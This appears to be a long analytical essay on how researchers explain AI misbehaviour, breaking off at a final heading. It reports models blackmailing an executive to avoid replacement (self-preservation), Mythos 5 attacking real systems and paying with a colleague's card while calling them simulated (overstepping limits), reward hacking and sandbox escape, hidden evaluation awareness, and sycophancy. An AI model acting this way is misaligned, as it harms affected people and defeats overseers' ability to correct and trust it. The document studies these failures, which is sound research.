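The closest precedent for the analysis of Mythos 5 concerns a different suspicion, that the model is being tested. In a well-known Anthropic evaluation, a model can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Opus 4.6 declined to do so in one run, and its chain of thought never mentioned that it might be in a test. But the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

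Nobody can check the NLA's output against what the model really believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead found that the output generally changed as expected when they varied how much a situation resembled a test, and when they separately altered activations associated with being tested. They also sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the NLA's output mentioned a test at any of them. By this measure, suspicion of being tested appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never expressed it in writing. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the NLA flagged only 2, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

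The method also missed a lot. In the blackmail evaluation, Opus 4.6 wrote about being in a test more often than the NLA detected it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The NLA's text often showed no sign of suspicion even at tokens right next to a written one. Its silence is therefore only weak evidence that the model suspected nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare one condition with another.

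### How the template lens works

The T-lens is much simpler. For a word $w$, researchers find the places $P_w$ where it occurs in a large body of text and average the model's activations just before it:

$$m_w = \frac{1}{|P_w|}\sum_{t \in P_w} h_{t-1}.$$

This average is the template, and the T-lens measures how strongly a new activation resembles it. A high score for "perhaps" means the model is in a state similar to its usual state when "perhaps" comes next, even if it then writes something else.

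The T-lens contains no language model that could make up a story, but its output is only a score for a single word. A high score for "perhaps" might reflect doubt about whether the internet is real, doubt about whether the next command will work, or just a sentence in which "perhaps" would fit. Anthropic treats agreement between the T-lens and an NLA as meaningful evidence that a concept was present in the activations, but warns that both tools are hard to interpret with confidence.

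### What the tools found in the 2026 incidents

Anthropic's September assessment reports activation results for Mythos 5 and the internal research model, but not for Opus 4.7, which had openly written that its target was real.

| Model and material | Signal | How often | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: token positions in sentences that describe the environment as simulated | Uncertainty words such as "probably" (T-lens) | 11.6% | 8.2% in a matched control |
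| Mythos 5: actions whose reasoning explicitly calls the environment simulated | "This is real" (NLA) | 44 of 234 (19%) | None reported |
| Mythos 5: follow-up answers that call its actions harmless and the environment simulated | Stable rationalisation (NLA) | 103 of 2,430 (4%) | None reported |
| Research model: answers that reject attacking real targets but continue with the task | Stable rationalisation (NLA) | 10 of 210 (5%) | No reliable signal in answers that chose to stop |

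A verbaliser samples its text, so two descriptions of the same activation can differ. Anthropic called a rationalisation signal stable if it appeared at 10 or more tokens of an answer in at least three of five samples.

#### Hidden doubt in Mythos 5

The T-lens result is consistent with Mythos 5 having doubts it did not express, since none of the sentences contained hedging words. But the difference is only 3.4 percentage points, and Anthropic gives few details of the control. Some of the difference may come from the fact that writers often put "probably" in sentences that state a guess, such as "this is a simulated internet".

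The NLA result is more striking. In one example, Mythos 5 wrote about a "simulated internet", while the NLA's text described the network as real. Anthropic counted only cases where the model had neither used the word "real" nor questioned the simulation in the surrounding reasoning, so the verbaliser could not simply have repeated an idea from that reasoning.

The word "real" might have entered the NLA's text in other ways. It can also mean that something works or is genuine. When Mythos 5 reached what it called a simulated payment page, the NLA's text referred to a real checkout page and listed its button and card fields. "Real" may describe the page there, rather than express a judgment about the world outside the exercise.

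Because the verbaliser is a full language model, it may also draw conclusions that the original model did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name this as their most serious worry about the method. It is particularly relevant to Mythos 5, because a verbaliser normally starts as a copy of the model under study, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the tool outputs as signs of a real system. If an activation encoded the details of a genuine website, the verbaliser could infer that the site was real, even if Mythos 5 never did so during the run.

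Researchers could settle much of this with a control, by running the NLA on a similar exercise in which the internet really was simulated. If "this is real" also appeared in about 19 per cent of those actions, the signal would not be evidence of hidden knowledge. A much lower rate would considerably strengthen the finding.

#### Signs of rationalisation

For some of Mythos 5's follow-up answers, the NLA's text included phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". This sounds as if the model had already decided what to do and was looking for an excuse. Anthropic offers a benign reading, that the phrase may simply describe what Mythos 5 was writing. In these answers it was arguing that its surroundings were simulated, and it would probably have carried on with the task afterwards.

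The research model's follow-up answers provide the only comparison for this signal. Anthropic asked the model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not, but in 210 of those it continued with its task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA produced a stable rationalisation signal in 10 of the 210, and no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

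This comparison can't rule out the benign reading. An answer that ends in stopping contains no argument for continuing, so an NLA that merely described the text would find nothing there either. The comparison group may also have been tiny, since only 15 of the 225 answers did not continue the task, though Anthropic may have included answers to other questions. If there were only 15, and the signal was just as common among them, there would be about an even chance of finding none. A better comparison would use answers in which a model correctly argues that it is in a simulation and then continues.

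In the research model's original transcript, the NLA gave a consistent signal of rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real and was looking for reasons to continue. Otherwise, Anthropic found no evidence in the transcript that the model had withheld doubts or secretly represented its environment as real. This is roughly what one would expect, since the model had debated the question at length in its chain of thought, and it suggests that the tools don't find hidden doubt everywhere.

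#### Anthropic's verdict

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 results inconclusive on their own, but says they weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It gives some weight to the fact that the model's inconsistent follow-up answers suggest the same thing. For the research model, it says the results weakly suggest that the model knowingly rationalised evidence. It ranks both interpretability and resampling results below written reasoning and follow-up answers as evidence.

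That caution is easier to defend here than it was for the replays, because a replay measures what a model does, while an NLA adds a second language model whose errors nobody can fully measure. The assessment also mentions that Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Better tools would not settle that disagreement. Mythos 5 could have encoded the information that a site was real without using it to decide anything, and people might reasonably disagree about whether that counts as knowing.

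An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which also limits how much of a transcript investigators can read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The research model's deliberation about the internet alone took roughly 50,000 tokens, so an NLA would write about 25 million tokens to describe all of it. Investigators have to choose which parts to read, and their choice can affect what they find.

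### From reading to intervention

None of the activation results on the 2026 incidents come from changing an activation, but researchers could do this with the method from the rabbit experiment. They could take an NLA description of the network as real, change "real" to "simulated", and add the resulting difference to Mythos 5's activations just before it committed to its plan. If the rate of harmful actions changed, that would be evidence that this information affected the decision. If the rate stayed the same while the model's statements changed, that would support the charge of recklessness.

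Researchers have run an experiment of this kind on the blackmail evaluation, in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. No real person was at risk, but the results drew wide attention in 2025. Anthropic has offered explanations of the behaviour at two levels.

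#### The desperation pattern

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for patterns in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations. The pattern for an emotion $e$ is the difference from the average across all emotions,

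$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}.$$

They then removed directions that also varied a lot in emotionally neutral text.

The patterns track meaning as well as emotional vocabulary. When a user mentions taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern strengthens as the dose rises to dangerous levels, even though only a number in the message changes. The patterns also influence choices. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to rate each activity, much as chess players are rated from their games. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

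Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that, in the blackmail evaluation, the "desperate" pattern was active while the model processed an email in which the executive begs a colleague to keep quiet. At that point the pattern reflected the executive's situation. It became active again as the model wrote its own response, and spiked when the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. It returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails.

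This reading alone could be a coincidence, so the researchers then steered the model, which means adding a multiple of a pattern to its activations while it runs. Without steering, the model committed blackmail 22 per cent of the time across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" pattern raised the rate, and adding the "calm" pattern lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced some extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." All of this work used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, and the released model rarely commits blackmail.

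Because "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects, steering probably did not just make the model behave erratically. But reducing "nervous" also made blackmail more common, as did adding a moderate amount of "angry". A large amount of "angry" led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with no secret to use as blackmail. The evidence that desperation can cause blackmail is much stronger than the evidence that it is the main cause.

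The evidence also concerns a tendency to blackmail, not a particular act. Artificially strengthening the desperation pattern shows what it can do at that higher strength, and adding calm is not the same as removing the desperation that was already there. To explain one particular act of blackmail, researchers would have to return to that transcript, remove the pattern where it spiked, and resample many times to bound the probability that desperation was necessary.

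A related experiment shows why this would be worth doing. On programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, adding "desperate" increased cheating about as much as subtracting "calm" did. Subtracting "calm" led to outbursts in capital letters, but with added desperation the reasoning was sometimes methodical and showed no emotion. In those cases, someone who read only the chain of thought would have missed the desperation that the researchers had added.

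#### Stories about hostile AI

Anthropic's other explanation concerns training. In *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Palat reports on the company's investigation of Claude Opus 4, which resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of the relevant scenarios. Anthropic first suspected that later training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. It now believes that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and that later training did not strengthen the tendency but did not suppress it enough either.

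Part of the evidence is that the behaviour went away when Anthropic changed its training. Examples of good behaviour had a limited effect. Examples that also explained why a response was right worked better, as did conversations in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas. Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the evaluation. These results show that later training can remove the tendency, but they are weak evidence of where it came from, because the same training might work whatever the cause. A direct test, which Palat doesn't mention, would be to train a model without the stories about hostile AI and see whether it still attempts blackmail.

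#### Whether the two accounts compete

The desperation account and the internet text account mostly answer different questions. The first describes the internal state that led to the behaviour, and the second describes what in training created the tendency. Internet text can't explain why a model committed blackmail in one run and not in another, because it shaped the same weights in both. Desperation could explain the difference if it was stronger in the run with the blackmail. Any explanation of why Opus 4 was so prone to blackmail when Haiku 4.5 was not has to include their training.

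The accounts are also compatible on timing. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's emotion patterns came from pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model also learns from stories about hostile AI. Later training changed how strongly the patterns activate. A model could have learned what a threatened AI does from those stories and what desperation is like from human writing in general, then combined the two when it played Alex.

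The two accounts could still conflict over which training text mattered. The researchers derived the "desperate" pattern from stories about characters in many situations, and novels and news reports often describe desperate people doing terrible things. If blackmail comes mainly from this general knowledge of human behaviour, removing every story about hostile AI would make little difference. If it comes mainly from those stories, a model trained without them should rarely commit blackmail, and adding the "desperate" pattern should do much less to bring the behaviour back. Researchers would need to run both experiments on the same model, but the existing evidence for one account comes from Opus 4 and the evidence for the other comes from an early Sonnet 4.5.

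## Developers' post-mortems that trace behaviour to training or instructions

When a released model misbehaves, its developer usually looks for recent changes in its training or instructions and seldom examines its activations. Anthropic, for example, thinks stories about hostile AI taught Claude to blackmail people. Such explanations mostly concern tendencies, and developers have tested some much better than others.

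### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The habit is not strictly an incident, because no single reply caused trouble, but the account is unusually detailed, and readers can inspect each step of the inference.

After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI counted the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The timing suggests that the new model was responsible, but a change in what users wrote about, due to a popular fantasy game for example, could also have caused the increase.

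The habit got worse with GPT-5.4, which provided the next clue. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt, and the "Nerdy" prompt asked for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

People chose the Nerdy setting themselves, and those who want a nerdy mentor may well talk more about dragons and dungeons. If they had asked for the same things as everyone else, the formula for the probability of necessity would imply at least a 98 per cent chance that a given goblin in a Nerdy response would not have appeared without the setting. Sending the same messages with and without the Nerdy prompt would control for differences in what users ask.

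OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning, the stage at which reward signals score the model's answers. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Because both answers responded to the same task, users' interests can't explain the difference in scores.

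Chance is an unlikely explanation too. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could yield 76.2 per cent is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more would favour creatures only about 1.3 per cent of the time. The comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word itself. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was for playfulness. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again.

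The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without the prompt. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concluded that the habit had transferred from answers given with the prompt to answers given without it. It suggested that rewarded answers contained the tic, some of the model's answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate given answers), and the next model learned the tic from those examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

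Transfer is plausible, but mentions of goblins would also have risen in parallel if some other part of training had encouraged them in both conditions. The loop explains how a few mentions could become many, but not why the early playful answers mentioned goblins rather than, say, wizards.

### What confirmed the goblin explanation

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell sharply. The fall adds little evidence that training caused the behaviour. If two thirds of the mentions came from Nerdy responses, and those users switched to a style with the average number of mentions, the total would have fallen by about 66 per cent whatever had happened in training.

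GPT-5.5 is better evidence, because it never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. By then the habit didn't need the Nerdy prompt, as one would expect if it had spread through training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* notes that the instruction appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI had published a few days before its explanation. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so outsiders could check that GPT-5.5 had the habit, though not where it came from.

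For later models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. Making both changes at once was a sensible repair, but it can't show what caused the behaviour, because filtering out the words would reduce mentions of goblins whatever had started them. The decisive test would be to repeat the relevant training with only the Nerdy reward removed, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

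The post-mortem also does not report using the model's internals. It relies entirely on word counts, reward scores and searches of training data. The case is still good, because several kinds of record point to the same reward, but the method depended on having a word to count. Bogdanovici argues in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that the same training could have spread habits that are harder to search for, such as a preference for certain ways of building an argument.

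### GPT-4o's sycophancy

A year earlier, OpenAI had a more serious problem with GPT-4o. An update that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names several changes in the update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

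The most specific suspected cause is a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To illustrate how this could happen with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points above the candid one. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the candid answer wins by $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, it loses by 0.2. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse which answer training encourages, even if neither signal changes.

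OpenAI gives no measurements of this kind for the actual signals. It says only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The rollback shows that something in the update caused the sycophancy, because the earlier version behaved better. It can't show which part was responsible, since it removed everything at once. OpenAI had tested the changes separately before combining them, but none of its pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, so the good results for each change don't show that it had no effect on sycophancy. To separate the effects of three changes, OpenAI would have to train a model with every combination of them, eight in all, and measure sycophancy in each. Removing one change at a time would not be enough, because if any two of them together could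 cause the behaviour, it would remain whichever one was removed.

On the Sunday before the rollback, OpenAI made an emergency change to the system prompt, which it says mitigated much of the harm. A change in instructions can therefore suppress behaviour that came from training, so a successful fix doesn't show where the problem started.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, blamed outdated instructions. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update added them to Grok's context at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and they stayed there for 16 hours.

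xAI said it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find which lines in Grok's instructions were responsible. An ablation here means deleting part of the instructions and running the model again. The company identified three lines: a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to match the extremist posts in a thread when it should have refused. Microsoft had given a similar reason for Bing's behaviour in 2023.

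This is the right experiment when the suspected cause is in the context. It needs no retraining, and a developer can repeat it hundreds of times in an afternoon. But xAI published no results, so readers don't know how often Grok produced hateful replies with all three lines present or with each one removed, or whether xAI tried deleting them in combination. Readers could use those rates to bound the probability that a given line was necessary.

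#### What outsiders could check

Most early reports blamed a different instruction, which xAI had added to Grok's public system prompt over the preceding weekend. It told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) says the behaviour appeared to stem from this update, and that xAI removed the line on Tuesday, 8 July. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, suggests Grok's training and the material it gathers probably contributed too.

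The timing slightly favours xAI's account, since the public line had been in place for days when the outdated instructions were added and the worst posts followed. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the public line again in the published prompt of the next model, Grok 4, so xAI evidently didn't consider it dangerous on its own. This is weak evidence about the incident, because Grok 4 was a different model and the line may have mattered only in combination with the other instructions.

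Outsiders could compare these dates and read the published prompts, but they had to rely on xAI's account of the ablations because they could not restore the old instructions and rerun the version of Grok that wrote the posts.

On 12 July, Musk wrote that several hours of work on the system prompt had not fixed the problem, and he blamed "too much garbage" in the underlying model, as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*. His explanation and the company's statement may answer different questions, though they seem to contradict each other. The old instructions are a good explanation of why Grok praised Hitler on 8 July and not a week earlier, provided the weights hadn't changed. But any explanation of why Grok reacted to those instructions by praising Hitler, when another chatbot might have been merely rude, has to involve its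 training.

A few days later, the name MechaHitler came up again for a different reason. Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the web and found the viral jokes about MechaHitler. An investigator who assumed that the old instructions had returned would have been wrong. Willison reproduces xAI's explanation and points to the public record of the resulting changes to the prompt.

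### The search for a training cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning

Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated. This behaviour was harder to explain because no instruction or update was an obvious cause. In its September assessment, Anthropic looked for the source of the model's biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

To measure biased reasoning, the researchers first built 12 simulated scenarios that elicited it from Mythos 5 and other models. They ran each scenario five times per model and had a language model score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6.

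However, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 scored worse than Mythos 5, averaging slightly more than 4.5, and some older models did worse still. Yet in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 39 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 22 per cent for Opus 4.7. The score therefore doesn't measure whatever made Mythos 5 so much more harmful.

#### Rates during training

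If reinforcement learning had rewarded biased reasoning, one would expect such reasoning to become more common during training. Anthropic used language models to flag training episodes in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. The rate fell from 3.4 per cent early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0 per cent near the end, and stayed roughly flat for Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

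Most of these episodes were mild. In 42 per cent of them the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check what it was doing, while excuses like "this isn't real" made up only 0.5 per cent. A separate scan looked for reckless or dishonest acts that models justified by saying their surroundings were simulated. It found them in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in flawed computer-use tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. In such tasks Mythos 5 guessed passwords and, in one example, paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

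In these tasks the model was right about being in a simulation. Anthropic suggests that training so much in simulated settings may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. The rates don't support this explanation very well. On the relevant family of tasks, the rate of such episodes fell from 0.65 to 0.14 per cent during Mythos 5's training. The rate was 0.21 per cent late in the training of Opus 5, a much better-behaved model.

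Falling rates are fair evidence that reinforcement learning as a whole did not encourage biased reasoning. But a few tasks could still have rewarded it while many others discouraged it, or the model could have learned it before reinforcement learning began. Anthropic could check more directly with a comparison like OpenAI's for goblins, by taking episodes from the same task, with and without biased reasoning, and seeing which got the higher reward.

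#### Training a second branch

Unlike the other post-mortems, Anthropic's includes a comparison between trained models. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained it further with a broader set of alignment environments, which are tasks meant to teach the model limits. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

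| Model | Mean score for biased reasoning (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint midway through training | 5.2 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |

Both branches started from the same weights, so nothing before that checkpoint can explain the difference between them. This is the best evidence about training in any of these cases, but it compares only one branch of each kind, in simulated scenarios. More importantly, it tests a remedy, and as with Claude's blackmail, the remedy might work whatever caused the behaviour.

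Leaving out a remedy during training can help explain a model's behaviour. Before release, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early alignment environments and one without. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake that probably made the model more misaligned. But only the released version had updated rewards that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. This could have contributed too, because a model that learns not to ask questions might become more inclined to settle doubts by itself.

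None of this yet connects the training difference to the attack. Anthropic could test for a connection by replaying the Mythos 5 transcript with the 2.8 branch, as it did with Opus 5. If the branch did not carry out the attack, the omitted training would be a much stronger candidate for a cause of the incident.

#### Adding a suspected cause on purpose

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) proposes that flawed training environments contributed to the summer's incidents. Some of these environments allow reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. To test this possible cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allow reward hacking. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to a greater degree than before this training.

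This shows that reward hacking in training can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. In the September assessment's simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, a version of Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while Mythos 5 never did. If the same training flaw had caused both models' behaviour, one might expect Mythos 5 to have carried out the attack at least occasionally.

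### Comparing the evidence

| Case | Correlation in logs or training records | Removing the suspected cause | Comparing trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Strong, from several kinds of record | Partial: the habit outlived the Nerdy prompt | None reported |
| GPT-4o | The behaviour arrived with the update | Only the whole update at once | None reported |
| Grok | The posts followed the change in instructions | Deletion of specific lines, with no figures published | Not needed to test an instruction |
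| Mythos 5 | None found: rates were flat or falling | No single cause identified to remove | Two branches from one checkpoint |

Correlations are easy to find and can identify the right cause, as they probably did for the goblins. Removing the suspected cause and seeing the behaviour stop is much more convincing, as long as the developer changes nothing else. Deleting a line from a prompt easily meets that condition, but a rollback almost never does. Retraining meets it only if the developer makes no other improvements in the same run, and commercial developers have little reason to hold those back.

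The effort these tests require helps explain why causes in training remain less certain than causes in instructions. Saved checkpoints reduce that effort. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer during training. It rolled back three days of training to a checkpoint that didn't yet have the habit, and changed the training environments before resuming. A developer that can date a habit to within three days has far fewer possible causes to test than one that discovers it after release.

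Developers also differ in how much they publish. xAI describes the most direct method of the four, but its account is the hardest for readers to check.

### What a mechanism would add

If OpenAI is right about the Nerdy reward, one could argue that nothing important remains to be explained, because OpenAI knows what to remove and a map of the features that lead to the word "goblin" would not change the fix. Developers can also find and diagnose problems without looking inside a model. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to do both by analysing how users respond to a model's mistakes.

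The argument for examining a model's internals is that knowing which training caused a behaviour often does not explain why the model generalised as it did. The clearest example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving bad advice, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers were certain of the training cause because they had introduced it themselves, but they did not understand why the misbehaviour spread beyond the kind they had trained.

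Researchers at OpenAI looked for the reason in GPT-4o's activations, using a sparse autoencoder. They compared the model before and after the harmful training and selected the features that had grown most. One was a feature for a "misaligned persona", which suggests that the model had learned to act like a certain kind of character, not just to give certain answers. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several of the features that shrank most are related to a helpful assistant. In both cases the researchers found causal links between the features and the model's behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start instead from misaligned answers and trace them to the features behind them, which is closer to what explaining an incident requires.

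A sceptic can reply that the repair didn't depend on finding the persona, because fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples is enough to restore good behaviour in a model with emergent misalignment.

In the goblin case, training may have strengthened the word itself or a playful character who likes goblins among other things. There is some evidence for the character. According to PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, which reads the figures from OpenAI's chart, goblin mentions rose by 737 per cent between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under the "Quirky" personality but fell under "Efficient" and "Professional". Filtering creatures out of the training data should solve the problem if training strengthened only the word, but if it strengthened the character, the filter will leave the character's other habits in place, including those that nobody knows how to count. To tell which it was, researchers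 could compare the model's features before and after the Nerdy training, suppress the ones that grew, and see whether other playful habits disappeared along with the goblins.

That is probably too much work to explain a verbal tic. The Mythos 5 case is different because the behaviour did real damage and the search of the model's training records found no cause. If researchers could identify the features that led the model to dismiss evidence of a real target, they could look for the training episodes that strengthened those features. Those episodes may not resemble the incident closely enough for a text search to find them.

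## Outside researchers' explanations of well-known model failures

Outsiders cannot search a company's training records, and they can rarely inspect the internals of the model that misbehaved. But anyone can inspect a model with public weights, and since 2023 researchers have used such models to explain several failures that became famous online. Most of these were errors that any user could reproduce, so they are much easier to study than a single bad conversation, though they are not incidents in the strict sense.

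### Glitch tokens

In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were clustering GPT-2's tokens by their embeddings, the starting vectors that a model assigns to tokens. A few odd tokens kept appearing near the centre, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the space is part of the token). They reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) that GPT-3 models behaved strangely when a prompt contained one of these tokens. When asked to repeat the token, a model might write a different word, avoid answering or insult the user.

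GPT-3's weights were private, so the clustering used GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model from another developer, as Rumbelow and Watkins's *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) describes. All of these models use the same list of tokens, so anyone could take the tokens identified from the open models and try them on GPT-3.

Commenters on the original post worked out much of the explanation. Many of the tokens were usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards one number at a time. Developers build the token list separately from the model, by giving frequent strings in a sample of text their own tokens. These usernames were evidently common in that sample but rare or absent in the text later used to train the model. GPT-3 therefore had a token for SolidGoldMagikarp but had learned almost nothing about it.

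Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, checked this explanation on two dozen open models. In a model with separate input and output vectors, training changes a token's input vector only when the token occurs, except that weight decay steadily shrinks it, so an unusually short vector is a sign of an under-trained token. The training text of one model, OLMo, is public, so Land and Bartolo could count how often each token occurred in it. Their signs of under-training tracked the true counts across ten orders of magnitude. They also prompted OLMo to repeat each of its roughly 50,000 tokens. It failed on 191, and 175 of these were among the 2 per cent of tokens whose vectors showed the strongest signs of under-training.

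The best evidence about the cause comes from two models that share a token list but were trained on different text. GPT-NeoX 20B's developers trained it on the same dataset they had used to build the list, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in the model. OLMo, which uses the same list but was trained on different text, has more than 170. The models also differ in other ways, but the comparison is close to a controlled experiment.

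Under-training explains why a model can't repeat the token, but not why GPT-3 answered one prompt with an insult and another with a wrong word. One commenter who tried to reproduce the results got the wrong words but none of the insults. ChatGPT appeared to be fixed by 14 February 2023, so researchers could no longer run such tests on the closed model that most people had used. But the general explanation held up in later models. Willison recorded GPT-4 misreading " davidjl", apparently part of another r/counting username, as "jndl" or "JDL".

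### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.8

In 2024 many chatbots said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce, a research lab, looked for the reason in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that made the same mistake. The lab had already trained a second model to write a description of every neuron in the first, as *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains. With these descriptions, a user can see which groups of neurons are active on a given question and switch some of them off.

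On the 9.11 question, the active neurons included some linked to Bible verses and dates. When Transluce suppressed them, the model gave the right answer. The explanation makes sense because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September.

Suppressing the Bible neurons is an intervention on the model that made the error, and few of the explanations of incidents in 2026 included one. But the question has only two possible answers, so almost any disturbance might turn a wrong answer into the right one. The result is much stronger evidence if suppressing the same number of unrelated neurons leaves the error in place, and if the model still gets other comparisons right with the Bible neurons off.

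A commenter on *Introducing Transluce* used the same tool on another well-known weakness, counting letters. Llama said there were no rs in "berry". Neurons for Indian cities and currency were active, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and when the commenter suppressed them, Llama correctly counted two. An interactive tool makes it easy to try one group of neurons after another until the answer improves, so a single success like this offers little more than a good hypothesis.

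Neither result shows that larger, closed chatbots made their mistakes for the same reason. Those models may also have had neurons for Bible verses, but outside researchers couldn't switch them off to test whether they caused the mistakes.

### The missing seahorse emoji

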